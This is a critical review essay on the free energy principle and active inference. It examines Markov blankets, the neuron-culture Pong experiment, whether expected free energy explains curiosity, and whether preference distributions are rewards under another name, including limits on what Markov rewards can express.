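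Later versions avoid these counterexamples by having the *most likely* internal state, given the blanket, encode the belief. Biehl and colleagues accept this but point out that this state is a function of the blanket. In the enzyme example, anyone who knows the receptors are bound already knows the fluid is 90% likely to be rich, so measuring the enzyme adds no information. It is then unclear why we should say the inside holds the belief rather than the blanket.

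Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) agreed in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that neither the wiring nor the blanket implies the other. They replied that the principle applies only to systems with both, and acknowledged that early formulations had not made this explicit. This deals with the counterexamples but leaves open how many real things have both. The mathematics was also unsettled then. Da Costa recalls realising as a student that the principle was an intuition that "did not yet admit rigorous mathematical and physical underpinnings".

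Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how often the conditions hold in the simplest case, linear systems whose parts affect one another weakly. They found that a blanket exists to a first approximation. At the next level of precision it usually fails, because a sensory or active state that affects both the inside and the outside makes the two correlated. The blanket survives only if these effects happen to cancel or the system has a special layout, such as a one-way loop of influence from the outside to the senses, the inside, the actions and back to the outside. Even in that loop, the blanket is lost when the couplings are stronger.

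The derivation also requires that no circulating motion link the inside with the outside. The motion of a noisy system has one part that heads towards more probable states and another that circulates among equally probable ones, like water that swirls round a basin as it drains. The circulating part, which physicists call solenoidal flow, keeps a system out of equilibrium, and living things are out of equilibrium.

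Aguilera and colleagues found that this almost never happens in their systems unless active states have no direct effect on the outside, sensory states have no direct effect on the inside, and all the remaining influences between groups are equally strong in both directions. Biehl and colleagues had arrived at a similar chain, running from external to sensory to active to internal states, and doubted that "sensory" and "active" were still the right names. Friston, Da Costa and Parr think such chains may be common where things affect only their neighbours. In a cell, for instance, the surface lies between the fluid and the filaments. This seems a reasonable description of the layout, but the equal strengths are harder to accept. A receptor would have to affect the sugar in the fluid as much as the sugar affects it, yet an organism's senses are useful largely because such influences are unequal.

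*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) raises the same problem for two standard models of systems out of equilibrium. It traces the original intuition to networks without loops, where a simple rule identifies the blanket from the connections. But an agent and its surroundings form a loop, because the agent acts on them and senses the result.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted most of these calculations and proposed going back to paths. This works for the blanket, because the wiring makes whole paths independent whatever the circulation, as the product of four factors shows. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* does not even assume a steady state. But the result relates the whole course of events inside to the whole course outside, so it does not establish that the cell's chemistry at noon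 encodes the state of the fluid at noon. It also still requires different blanket paths to produce different internal paths. For nonlinear systems, the paper supports this only with the observation that many mathematical maps have the property.

### Whether averages describe behaviour

Aguilera and colleagues' other objection applies even when the principle's conditions hold. We can calculate how the outside is changing, given the blanket, in two ways. One is to take every moment when the receptors are, say, half bound, and average the rate at which the sugar level is changing. The other is to follow one cell through time and see how the most likely sugar level changes as its receptors change. The principle links free energy to the first quantity, but a claim that the cell tracks its surroundings is about the second.

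These two quantities can be very different. If a random fluctuation binds more receptors, the most likely sugar level jumps, even if the average rate of change at each receptor level is zero. In simulations by Aguilera and colleagues, the two diverged even with very little noise. In their weakly coupled systems, the two agreed only if there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. Aguilera and colleagues compare the principle to the statement that a population maximises its fitness on average, which tells us little about what any one animal will do next.

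Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that the two quantities differ and that several core papers seem to equate them. They blame unfortunate notation in a 2020 paper and maintain that the principle never depended on the mistake. They add that the principle does not determine whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described as doing so. In a separate comment, Sakthivadivel argues that the principle offers little insight into linear systems "because linear systems are not interesting". On average they settle to a fixed point and stay there, so their internal states have nothing to track.

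These replies defend the principle by weakening it. It may still be informative about nonlinear systems, as Sakthivadivel conjectures, but this has to be shown case by case. If the principle does not imply that a system really minimises anything, it cannot by itself explain why an animal does one thing rather than another.

### A boundary in the model or in the world

The Markov blanket matters for agency because an agent needs a boundary of its own. Jelle Bruineberg and three co-authors argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that a Markov blanket cannot provide one. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) summarise their argument in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for inference, to identify which variables in a model matter for estimating another. Bruineberg and colleagues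 call these "Pearl blankets", and use "Friston blankets" for blankets that are supposed to be the real boundaries of things. They object that people establish a Pearl blanket and then draw conclusions about a Friston blanket.

A Markov blanket need not be a physical boundary such as a membrane. Friston, Da Costa and Parr give a good example, though they use it to make another point. In a system without memory, the present state is a Markov blanket between the past and the future, because once we know the present, the past doesn't help us predict what comes next.

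*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one static and the other changing over time, and that the principle can be treated as just a useful way of modelling. The first point is correct but does not answer the objection, because a construct can be the same in both settings without being a physical boundary in either. The second gives up the claim that Bruineberg and colleagues were attacking. If the blanket is part of our model, it shows where we have drawn a boundary, and we need another reason to think that the organism separates itself from its surroundings at the same place.

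More recent work makes blankets easier to find but does not remove this difficulty. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines a type of object by the statistics of its blanket's path. The paper notes that this definition depends on the environment, so the same piece of matter might count as a different type of object in different surroundings.

### Neurons that play Pong

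Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested an idea drawn from the free energy principle, that neurons will act to avoid unpredictable input. They grew cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes and connected the culture to a version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

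This set-up had no reward in the usual sense. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes gave the culture the same pulse, at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at 5 Hz, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. If neurons avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball.

Over 239 sessions, the cultures had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five (t = 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells). Performance did not improve in the controls, which were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving information about the ball, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. The noise-driven paddle moved the most but did not perform better, so more paddle movement alone does not explain the cultures' improvement.

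If we treat each session as a separate comparison of early and late play, these t values correspond to a substantial improvement of between half and one standard deviation. But the sessions came from only 20 cultures, and repeated sessions with the same culture are not independent. The human cells also started out worse than the empty chips, which accounts for part of their larger gain. By the end, their average rally was longer than every control's, but they beat only the noise-driven paddle on the number of long rallies.

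In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback. Some cultures received the stimulation described above. For a second group, a miss led to a period of silence before the ball restarted in a random direction. A third group received no feedback, and the ball bounced back after a miss. Only the first group improved significantly during a session. The second group did worse than the first but better than the third. Performance did not improve significantly from one day to the next.

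So feedback matters, but it is less clear that predictability is the reason. The stimulation after a hit also differed from that after a miss in length, frequency and the number of electrodes active at once. Neurons change their connections in response to electrical stimulation, and a strong pulse to the whole culture just after a hit might strengthen whatever activity came before it. The pulse would then act as a reward, whether or not it was predictable. A better control would match the two kinds of stimulation on everything except predictability.

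One of the experiment's measurements is also hard to reconcile with the free energy explanation. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for surprise. As they had predicted, it rose after unpredictable stimulation. But entropy adjusted for the amount of activity was even higher after silent periods, and the cultures given those periods did not improve significantly. If neurons learn by avoiding states of high surprise, they should have learned at least as well from the silent periods. Kagan and colleagues caution that the entropy of a culture's activity need not match the entropy of its input.

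The paper's title suggests more than its results show. Kagan and colleagues use "sentience" to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which does not require experience. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the system, describes the system more modestly as a closed loop in which neurons receive stimulation from a simulated game and respond to it.

A 2025 follow-up, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares the cultures with deep reinforcement learning. The comparison is relevant to how quickly the cultures learn from a given amount of play, but not to why they learn. A more direct test of the free energy explanation would be to swap the feedback, so that hits led to unpredictable stimulation and misses to the regular pulse. If the explanation is right, the cultures should learn to avoid the ball.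 The neurons may already tend to avoid unpredictable input, but the experimenters made hitting the ball the goal by choosing which outcome led to that input.

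## Whether exploration follows from the physics

Programs that learn by trial and error need a reason to explore, and designers often provide one by adding a bonus for information or novelty to the reward. Proponents of active inference claim an advantage because minimising expected free energy already favours gathering information. If physics requires agents to minimise expected free energy, curiosity follows from physics. The derivation from precise agents does not establish this, since such agents have no ambiguity to reduce, so the claim depends on the other derivations.

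### An argument from consistency

The oldest derivation is a reductio ad absurdum, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) reconstruct in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*. An agent's choices depend on its prior beliefs about which course of action it will take. According to the free energy principle, everything about the agent, including whatever encodes those beliefs, changes to minimise free energy. If the agent did not expect to minimise free energy in future, it would choose actions that failed to minimise it, and so would not be a free-energy minimiser. The only consistent belief is therefore that it will choose actions that minimise free energy. Since it doesn't know what it will observe, it must use an expected value.

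The argument applies only to agents that have beliefs about their own future actions, which a thermostat presumably lacks. It also leaves open what "free energy in future" means, which is a more serious gap. Variational free energy measures how well an agent's beliefs fit an observation it has already made. This measure can be extended to future observations in more than one way, and the argument gives no reason to choose expected free energy.

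### An argument from steady state

Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, call active inference a "first principle" account, grounded in statistical physics. They consider a system that settles into a steady state, in which the distribution of its final states no longer depends on where it started. They treat this distribution as the agent's preferences and define a quantity called the Gibbs energy:

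G = risk + β × ambiguity

The average improbability of the agent's courses of action provably equals the average Gibbs energy exactly when the system reaches its steady state. The number β is the uncertainty about which course of action the agent took, given its final state, divided by the uncertainty about its observation, given the same state. If β is 0, ambiguity drops out and the formula becomes the one engineers use in KL control, which steers a system towards a target distribution. The formula is expected free energy only if β is 1.

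Suppose a robot turns left or right with equal probability and ends up in one of two rooms. A left turn takes it to room A 80% of the time, and a right turn takes it to room B 80% of the time. If we know which room it is in, our uncertainty about which way it turned is 0.50 nats. If the robot's camera identifies the room correctly 80% of the time, the uncertainty about its observation is also 0.50 nats, so β is 1. With a camera that is right 95% of the time, β is 2.5. The robot ends up in each room half the time with either camera, so the steady state over rooms does not determine β.

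Da Costa and colleagues recognise that their proof yields a family of formulas. To select β = 1, they rely on "a slightly stronger statement" about systems with a Markov blanket, taken from earlier work on the physics of steady states. So their proof does not include the step that produces expected free energy. That step belongs to the version of the free energy principle that Biehl, Aguilera and their colleagues criticised. Millidge and colleagues add that this approach does not solve the problem, because one must then explain why agents should minimise a Gibbs energy.

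The 2020 argument is also in tension with the later one from precise agents. It associates β = 0 with classical systems, whose route can be inferred from where they start and finish, and higher values with animals such as mice, which could have arrived by many routes. The later argument treats animals as classical. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because one concerns final states and the other whole paths, but they justify the same formula in different ways.

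### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues propose a more direct extension of variational free energy. They keep its formula, apply it to a future observation and average over the observations the agent predicts. The result, which they call the free energy of the future (FEF), differs from expected free energy (EFE) in one term:

FEF = E[ ln Q(s | o, a) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

EFE = E[ ln Q(s | a) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

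Here s is the hidden state at some future time, o is the observation, a is the course of action, Q gives the agent's predictions and P̃ is its preference model. FEF contains what the agent will believe about the state after the observation, and EFE contains what it believes beforehand. Subtracting one from the other gives

FEF − EFE = E[ ln Q(s | o, a) − ln Q(s | a) ]

The expected free energy (EFE) equals the free energy of the future (FEF) minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity in EFE is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

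FEF discourages exploration because free energy includes a penalty, called complexity, for changing beliefs. This penalty is useful in perception, where the observation has already arrived, because it keeps the agent from revising its beliefs more than the evidence warrants. But an agent choosing what to observe can avoid the penalty by not looking at anything that might change its beliefs.

Extending free energy into the future can also change how it relates to surprise, which here means the improbability of observations under the agent's preferences. Variational free energy is never less than surprise, so lowering it limits how large the surprise can be. FEF bounds expected surprise in the same way. EFE does not, because it equals expected surprise minus information gain when the agent's inferences are accurate. An agent can therefore lower its EFE by learning more, even if its observations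 remain just as surprising.

Millidge and colleagues also examine attempts to derive EFE directly from expected surprise. One attempt reaches the right expression but averages it as if observations and states were unrelated. Fixing this derivation requires assuming either that they are unrelated or that observations never change the agent's beliefs, and in both cases the agent has nothing to infer. The paper considers only discrete time, and Millidge and colleagues allow that a principled origin for exploration might exist in continuous time.

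### An example with two actions

Millidge and colleagues offer a third quantity, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF). It is the divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it prefers:

FEEF = D( Q(o, s | a) ‖ P̃(o, s) )

One advantage of the free energy of the expected future (FEEF) is that it becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known, so an agent could use the same quantity for perception and planning. Expected free energy (EFE) does not become variational free energy in this way. Millidge and colleagues also say that FEEF leads to the same information-seeking behaviour as EFE.

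A small example can test this. A robot assigns equal probability to its battery being high or low, and its preferences are also split equally between the two, so it has nothing to gain by changing the charge. It can read a perfectly accurate gauge, or it can watch a faulty lamp that lights up at random 10% of the time, whatever the charge. Neither action affects the battery. The robot favours the action with the lower score, and the scores are given below in nats.

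| | Read the gauge | Watch the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.33 |
| FEF | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| EFE | 0 | 0.33 |
| FEEF | 0 | 0 |

A robot that minimises FEF watches the lamp, which is useless but fairly predictable. One that minimises EFE reads the gauge, and one that minimises FEEF has no reason to prefer either.

The tie arises because FEEF is EFE minus ambiguity. Millidge and colleagues describe the subtracted term as a further exploratory drive, towards situations where observations are uncertain. Here that drive exactly cancels the robot's aversion to the faulty lamp. If the agent's preferences are about observations and its inferences are exact, FEEF reduces to the divergence between predicted and preferred observations. The formula can still include an information gain term, but the other term then offsets it exactly. So FEEF has a clear rationale,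 but at a single time step it does not reward information for its own sake.

FEF also depends on how one specifies the preferences. An appendix to the paper shows that if the preferences are about observations and inference is exact, FEF equals expected surprise. The robot is then neither rewarded nor penalised for learning.

Even EFE encourages exploration less than the table suggests. If we replace the lamp with a blank wall, which always looks the same, the wall has no ambiguity, so its EFE is 0, the same as the gauge's. When preferences are about states, EFE steers the robot away from noisy observations, but not necessarily towards informative ones.

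### Four formulas that do not quite agree

This difference matters because researchers in active inference write expected free energy in several ways and usually treat them as equivalent. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) examines whether four formulas all follow from a single definition, a question it calls the unification problem. It separates the distribution the agent forecasts from the one it wants, since papers often use the same symbol for both.

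The two definitions tried both add ambiguity to a risk term. The first uses risk over observations, which compares predicted with preferred observations, and the second uses risk over states.

| Formula | Defined by risk over observations | Defined by risk over states |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | Definition | Not recovered |
| Information gain and preferred observations | Equal | Not recovered |
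| Risk over states plus ambiguity | Upper bound | Definition |
| Entropy of states and fit with preferences | Upper bound | Equal |

Champion and colleagues start from risk over observations and recover all four formulations of expected free energy, but two of them only as upper bounds. This is a fairly weak unification, because the action with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest expected free energy.

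The proof's assumption that states produce observations in the same way in the forecast and in the preferences also restricts what an agent can want. Suppose a robot's battery indicator matches the charge 60% of the time, and the robot would like it to read "high" 80% of the time. Its preferences would have to assign probability 2 to a high charge and −1 to a low charge, which is impossible. With this indicator, the robot can only prefer to see "high" between 40% and 60% of the time.

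Starting from risk over states avoids the restriction but recovers only two of the four formulas, and loses the one that explicitly rewards information gain. This is a problem for the claim about curiosity because risk over states is the version with a known justification, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. Champion and colleagues know of no comparable justification for the version that includes information gain, though they leave open the possibility that other definitions might do better.

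### Curiosity as a prior

Some researchers have made ordinary variational free energy produce exploration by changing the model to which they apply it. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, add "epistemic priors", which make some actions and states more probable in the agent's model because of what the agent could learn from them. (A prior is the probability a model gives to something before taking an observation into account.) Two of them are

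P̃(a) ∝ exp( H[Q(s | a)] )

P̃(s) ∝ exp( −H[Q(o | s)] )

where H is entropy. The prior on actions favours those that leave many future states open, and the prior on states favours those that give clear observations. If the agent is also learning how its world works, a third prior favours observations that would teach it something. Nuijten and colleagues prove that minimising variational free energy in this enlarged model amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a complexity cost.

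The proof works because free energy contains the negative logarithm of every prior. For the prior exp(−H[Q(o | s)]), that is H[Q(o | s)], whose average is the ambiguity. The prior on actions similarly supplies the part of the risk that the preferences leave out. Earlier methods, which Nuijten and colleagues review, subtracted an information term from the free energy directly. The new method puts this term into the model, so the agent can use one procedure for perception and planning.

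This helps engineers, but it doesn't explain why an agent should be curious. If we change the minus sign in the prior on states to a plus, the same procedure produces a robot drawn to faulty lamps. Variational free energy is equally compatible with both robots, so the designer must choose which to build.

De Vries (2026) argues in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that exploration emerges when small agents combine into larger ones and is "not an ad-hoc mechanism". Fast fluctuations average out, so the larger agent is nearly a precise agent. Any remaining uncertainty is about the environment, and the agent can act to reduce it. De Vries regards epistemic priors as another way to achieve a similar effect.

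The weak step in the argument is from the claim that a precise agent can explore to the claim that it will. Being uncertain only about the environment does not give a system a reason to reduce that uncertainty. A thermostat, for example, is also a precise agent, but it does not try to find out the weather forecast.

### Information the agent can use

To explore well, an agent with a drive to gather information must also be able to plan around what it might learn. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, July 2026) separates the drive from the planning in a simulated maze. The agent does not know which of two places holds the goal. It can visit a cue that reveals the answer, but it then resumes from a random location. It also has a control that sets how reliably its moves work. At the highest setting, it can reach the goal for a reward of 1, but it receives −1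 if it ends up anywhere else. At lower settings, it tends to fall into a safe area with a reward of 0.33.

After the cue, the right move depends on where the agent lands and what it has learned. A fixed sequence of actions cannot allow for this, but a policy can. Nuijten and de Vries ran each of six methods 100 times, including these four:

| Method | Visited the cue | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
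| Policy, no epistemic priors | 0% | 44% |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of future states | 100% | 1% |
| Epistemic priors and policy | 100% | 98% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 95% |

Sophisticated inference, an earlier form of active inference, searches through a tree of possible futures. The new method does about as well without this search. The agent whose planned actions could not depend on future states always visited the cue but almost never used what it learned.

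In this maze the cue is worth visiting for the reward alone, although Nuijten and colleagues call epistemic priors "necessary and sufficient" for the kind of information-gathering that distinguishes active inference. Guessing between the two places earns 0 on average and the safe area 0.33, while the agents with epistemic priors and a policy averaged 0.97. A planner that maximised expected reward, and kept track of what it would know at each step, would go to the cue without any bonus. The 0% in the top row seems to arise because that method's planned actions could depend on the location of the goal whether or not it had visited the cue, so it could plan as if it would learn the location anyway.

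This kind of information is valuable because it serves a goal the agent already has, so any account that provides goals and competent planning can explain why the agent seeks it. Minimising expected free energy can also lead an agent to seek information that serves none of its goals. In the example of the gauge and the lamp, the robot had no preference between a high and a low battery, and a reward maximiser with nothing else at stake would have had no reason to choose the gauge over the lamp. The robot that minimised expected free energy still read the gauge, because its designer had chosen a score that penalises ambiguity.

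## Whether preferences are rewards under another name

An active inference agent has a preference distribution instead of a reward signal, but simple algebra converts any preference distribution into a reward function and back. If the two are the same thing, active inference still relies on the assumption it was supposed to replace, under a different name.

### Turning one into the other

Suppose that outcome x earns a reward R(x). The matching preference distribution is

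P̃(x) = exp(R(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the other direction, R(x) is ln P̃(x) plus any constant. If the can-collecting robot prefers its battery to be high nine times in ten, a high charge is worth ln 9, or 2.2, more than a low one.

Substituting this into the formula for risk gives

risk = −E[R] − H + ln Z

where H is the entropy of the outcomes predicted under the action. The last term is the same for every action, so an agent that minimises risk maximises expected reward plus entropy. The entropy can change what it does. A plan that is certain to keep the robot's battery high has a risk of 0.11 nats, while a plan that lets it run low one time in ten has a risk of zero, because it matches the preferences exactly. A reward maximiser would choose certainty, and a risk minimiser would choose the other plan.

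The size of the rewards matters too. Doubling them all doesn't change how a reward maximiser behaves, but it raises the preference for a high battery from 90% to 99%, and entropy matters less relative to reward. With very large rewards, the two kinds of agent nearly always act the same way.

Da Costa and colleagues take this correspondence as evidence that active inference is the more general theory. They say it underlies expected utility theory, game theory and reinforcement learning, and that any reinforcement learning agent meeting their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit preferences. A sceptic can use the same equation to describe every active inference agent as having a reward function, a taste for varied outcomes and, in a partially observed world, a dislike of ambiguity.

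We can't use the algebra to tell which description is more basic, because it converts rewards into preferences as easily as preferences into rewards. It does show that replacing rewards with preferences leaves the origin of goals unexplained. We would still need to explain why the robot prefers a high battery nine times in ten, just as we would need to explain why it gets a reward of 2.2 for one.

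### Two bridges from reward to inference

Engineers had already connected preferences and rewards in a method called control as inference. They take the paths a system would follow by default, multiply the probability of each by the exponential of its reward, and look for actions that make the system's paths resemble this reweighted distribution. Choosing good actions then means inferring what the system would have done, given that things went well. Da Costa and colleagues describe this method as minimising risk but not ambiguity.

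Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, builds another bridge, from economics. The thesis in the title is that expected utility is a special case of active inference. Kuhn begins with an agent that maximises utility but can only deliberate so much. It maximises

E[U] − (1/β) D(Q ‖ P)

where P is the distribution of outcomes it would get without deliberating, Q is the distribution it gets by deliberating, and β is larger when deliberation is cheaper. The best Q is proportional to P × exp(βU).

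Suppose that the robot's battery would be high half the time by default, and that a high charge has a utility of 2.2 and a low one 0. The best trade-off between utility and effort is then a high battery 90% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 2. Active inference would treat this distribution as what the robot wants, but here it is a compromise between what the robot wants (a battery that is always high) and the effort of deliberation. We could not tell which description was right by watching the robot, unless we could make deliberation easier and see whether its "preferences" changed.

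Kuhn then takes this best distribution as the bounded agent's target and shows that, in an MDP, the agent chooses as an active inference agent would. This step requires the default distribution to be the same for every action, since otherwise the term Kuhn treats as constant varies with the action. In a POMDP the two agents differ, because the bounded agent minimises the free energy of the expected future, which is expected free energy without the ambiguity term.

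Kuhn concludes that active inference subsumes agents whose utility is their reward, but not expected utility in general. Economists usually apply a utility function to the reward, so that a second thousand dollars can be worth less than the first. Active inference could do the same by giving each agent its own preferences, but Kuhn thinks this is hard to reconcile with the theory's physicalist philosophy. That objection seems too strong, since the preferences in the derivation from precise agents already differ between agents. The problem is instead that no physical law fixes how much log preference a dollar is worth.

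### The T-maze

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate the difference between preferences and rewards with a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the middle and makes two moves, each to any of four places: the top left, the top right, the bottom, or the middle again. One of the top arms pays $1,000 for each step spent there, and the other costs $1,000 a step. The agent does not know which is which. The bottom arm pays nothing but contains a coloured cue that shows which top arm pays.

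They compare three agents:

| Agent | First move | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Goes to the cue | $1,000 for certain |
| Expected reward | Picks any of the four places at random | $2,000, $1,000 or $0, equally likely, if it leaves the middle; $1,000, −$1,000 or, half the time, $0 if it stays |
| Expected reward plus information gain | Picks any arm at random | $2,000, $1,000 or $0, equally likely |

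Da Costa and colleagues conclude that active inference is sensitive to information and averse to risk. In their analysis, adding information gain to reward produces only the sensitivity to information, and reward alone produces neither. They add that most people would choose the cue.

The reward maximiser in this comparison considers only the first move. It is indifferent between all four places because each has an expected reward of zero on that move. But the task has two moves, and a reinforcement learning agent maximises its total return over both. An agent that plans ahead knows that if it goes to the cue first, it will collect $1,000 on the second move. Trying a top arm first also has an expected return of $1,000, because the agent gains or loses $1,000 and then, knowing where the money is, collects $1,000. Waiting in the middle gives it no information, so its expected return over both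 moves is zero. The planner therefore never waits, even without a bonus for information.

Kuhn makes the same point about an earlier version of the maze, in which an agent that enters a top arm cannot leave. The expected reward there is 0 for gambling and 1 for going to the cue, so an ordinary reward maximiser goes to the cue. In the newer maze, a planner is indifferent between the cue and the gamble, so only risk aversion, in the everyday sense of disliking gambles, can explain a preference for the cue.

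The active inference agent may not have this aversion. Da Costa and colleagues explain its first move partly by ambiguity, which they say is lower in the arms than in the middle because the arms reveal where the money is. But ambiguity is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe once the state is known, and in this maze the state includes both the agent's place and the location of the money. Someone who knows both can predict exactly what the agent will see, which is its location and any payoff or cue colour, so the ambiguity is zero for all four moves. The arms offer information gain that the middle does not, but information gain is a different quantity from ambiguity.

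The risk is also the same for all four. If the log preferences equal the payoffs, the average log preference is zero at each place, because gains and losses cancel out at the top. Each move leaves the same two equally likely states, one for each location of the money, so the entropy is always ln 2. (The appendix prints the log preferences with the wrong sign, which doesn't affect the tie.) Planning a second move that depends on what the agent has seen rules out waiting, but the cue and the gamble still tie. Under the stated model, an agent that minimises risk plus ambiguity is therefore as indifferent to the gamble as a reward maximiser is.

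Da Costa and colleagues concede that a reward maximiser behaves exactly like their active inference agent if its rewards are changed so that waiting in the middle costs $1 and the loss becomes $1,001. For a reward maximiser that plans both moves, the extra dollar of loss is enough by itself, because it lowers the value of the gamble to $999.50.

They object that such adjustments are arbitrary. Nobody can say whether the loss should be $1,001 or $1,005, and in a complicated environment the choice could have unexpected effects. They recommend leaving the true payoffs alone and putting caution into the objective, which is reasonable if the objective does supply the caution. Kuhn replies that economists do the same thing in a principled way, by making utility rise less steeply as winnings grow. If utility is the square root of the total in thousands of dollars, the cue is worth 1 and the gamble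 0.71. The curve's shape is also a choice, but economists can estimate it from the gambles people accept.

Kuhn also gives an example in which active inference is not cautious. A paraglider can climb a mountain 1 km high, with a 60% chance of reaching the top, or one 1.5 km high, with a 40% chance. Failing either climb means ending up in a chasm, which is worth nothing. Both climbs have an average height of 0.6 km and their outcomes have the same entropy, so an active inference agent whose log preferences equal the heights is indifferent between them. A risk-averse utility maximiser chooses the safer mountain.

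The entropy term can even make the agent seek out gambles. If the agent is offered a sure payoff of 1 or a coin toss between 0 and 2, with log preferences equal to the payoffs, it takes the coin toss because the uncertain outcome has 0.69 nats more entropy. Minimising risk does steer an agent away from outcomes with a very low preference probability, as Da Costa and colleagues say, but a reward maximiser also avoids such outcomes, because their very large negative log preferences are equivalent to very large losses.

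### Which goals a reward can express

The conversion works for any preference distribution over outcomes, but reinforcement learning normally uses a narrower kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The reward hypothesis, that maximising a summed reward can capture all goals, is much more doubtful if the reward must be Markov.

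In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice can specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of events. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward in a given environment or establish that none exists.

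One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions. It is like a corridor with two doors, one after the other. A robot going through can lock each door or leave it open, and the building is secure as long as it locks at least one. Alice wants Bob to treat the three secure policies as equally good and leaving both doors open as worse. The state records only which door the robot has reached. Because locking both doors must be as good as locking just the first, locking the second must earn the same reward as leaving it open. The same reasoning applies to the first door. Leaving both open then earns as much as any other policy.

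Alice can avoid this problem by requiring only that every secure policy be better than the insecure one. A reward of 1 for each locked door achieves this, but it also gives Bob more reward for locking both doors than for locking one, which Alice did not intend.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a Markov reward exists. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions are the standard ones from decision theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

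- *Completeness:* for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Independence:* mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice does not change the preference.
- *Continuity:* if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms guarantee a utility function u over histories, from which we can define a reward for each new experience as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. This makes the reward hypothesis true, but in a rather trivial sense. Calculating the reward can require remembering everything that has happened, so it is not Markov.

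Their fifth condition supplies what is missing. Put the same experience t in front of two histories, and the strength of the preference between them must change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that does not depend on which histories they are. A preference relation meets all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The corridor task becomes expressible if the discount can depend on what has just happened. The robot earns 1 for locking the first door, and the discount is then 0, so later rewards don't count. If it leaves the first door open, the discount is 1, and it earns 1 for locking the second. All three secure policies score 1 and the insecure one scores 0.

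A Markov reward still cannot express some other goals. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". An agent with this goal prefers going left if it has just gone left, and right if it has just gone right. The discount factor can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it, so no Markov reward expresses the goal unless the state records the agent's last direction. Similarly, the square-root utility from the T-maze requires the state to include a running total of winnings, because how much another thousand dollars matters depends on how much the agent has already won.

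The standard conditions exclude some goals too. Abel and colleagues point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, though some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice cannot be ranked against each other. Independence rules out some attitudes to risk, such as the special value people often place on certainty, but it allows ordinary risk aversion, such as that described by a square-root utility function.

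Preference distributions avoid some of these limits on what a Markov reward can express. A distribution over whole paths can favour paths that keep to one direction, without dividing the preference among steps. A Markov reward cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only optimal policy, because if all three throws are optimal, so is playing rock every time. By contrast, an agent that minimises the divergence between the distribution of its throws and a uniform preference distribution has to play all three equally often.

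This advantage is limited because a reward that depends on the whole history can also favour keeping to one direction, and a reward maximiser with an added entropy bonus will also mix its throws. In the T-maze, Da Costa and colleagues gave their agent a separate preference for each step, so it had no such advantage over an agent with a Markov reward.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

A reward may express many goals, but this is poor evidence that a system is pursuing one. The proof in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* includes a method for making any set of permitted actions optimal. In each state, permitted actions get a reward of 0 and all others get −1. If we permit only what a system already does, its behaviour is uniquely optimal. By this method, even the broken thermostat, whose output never changes, maximises a reward for keeping its output constant.

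If we permit every action instead, the reward is zero everywhere. Like any constant utility function, it fits all behaviour, so it predicts nothing. The tailored reward makes predictions only because we copied the behaviour into it. Neither reward explains why the system behaves as it does.

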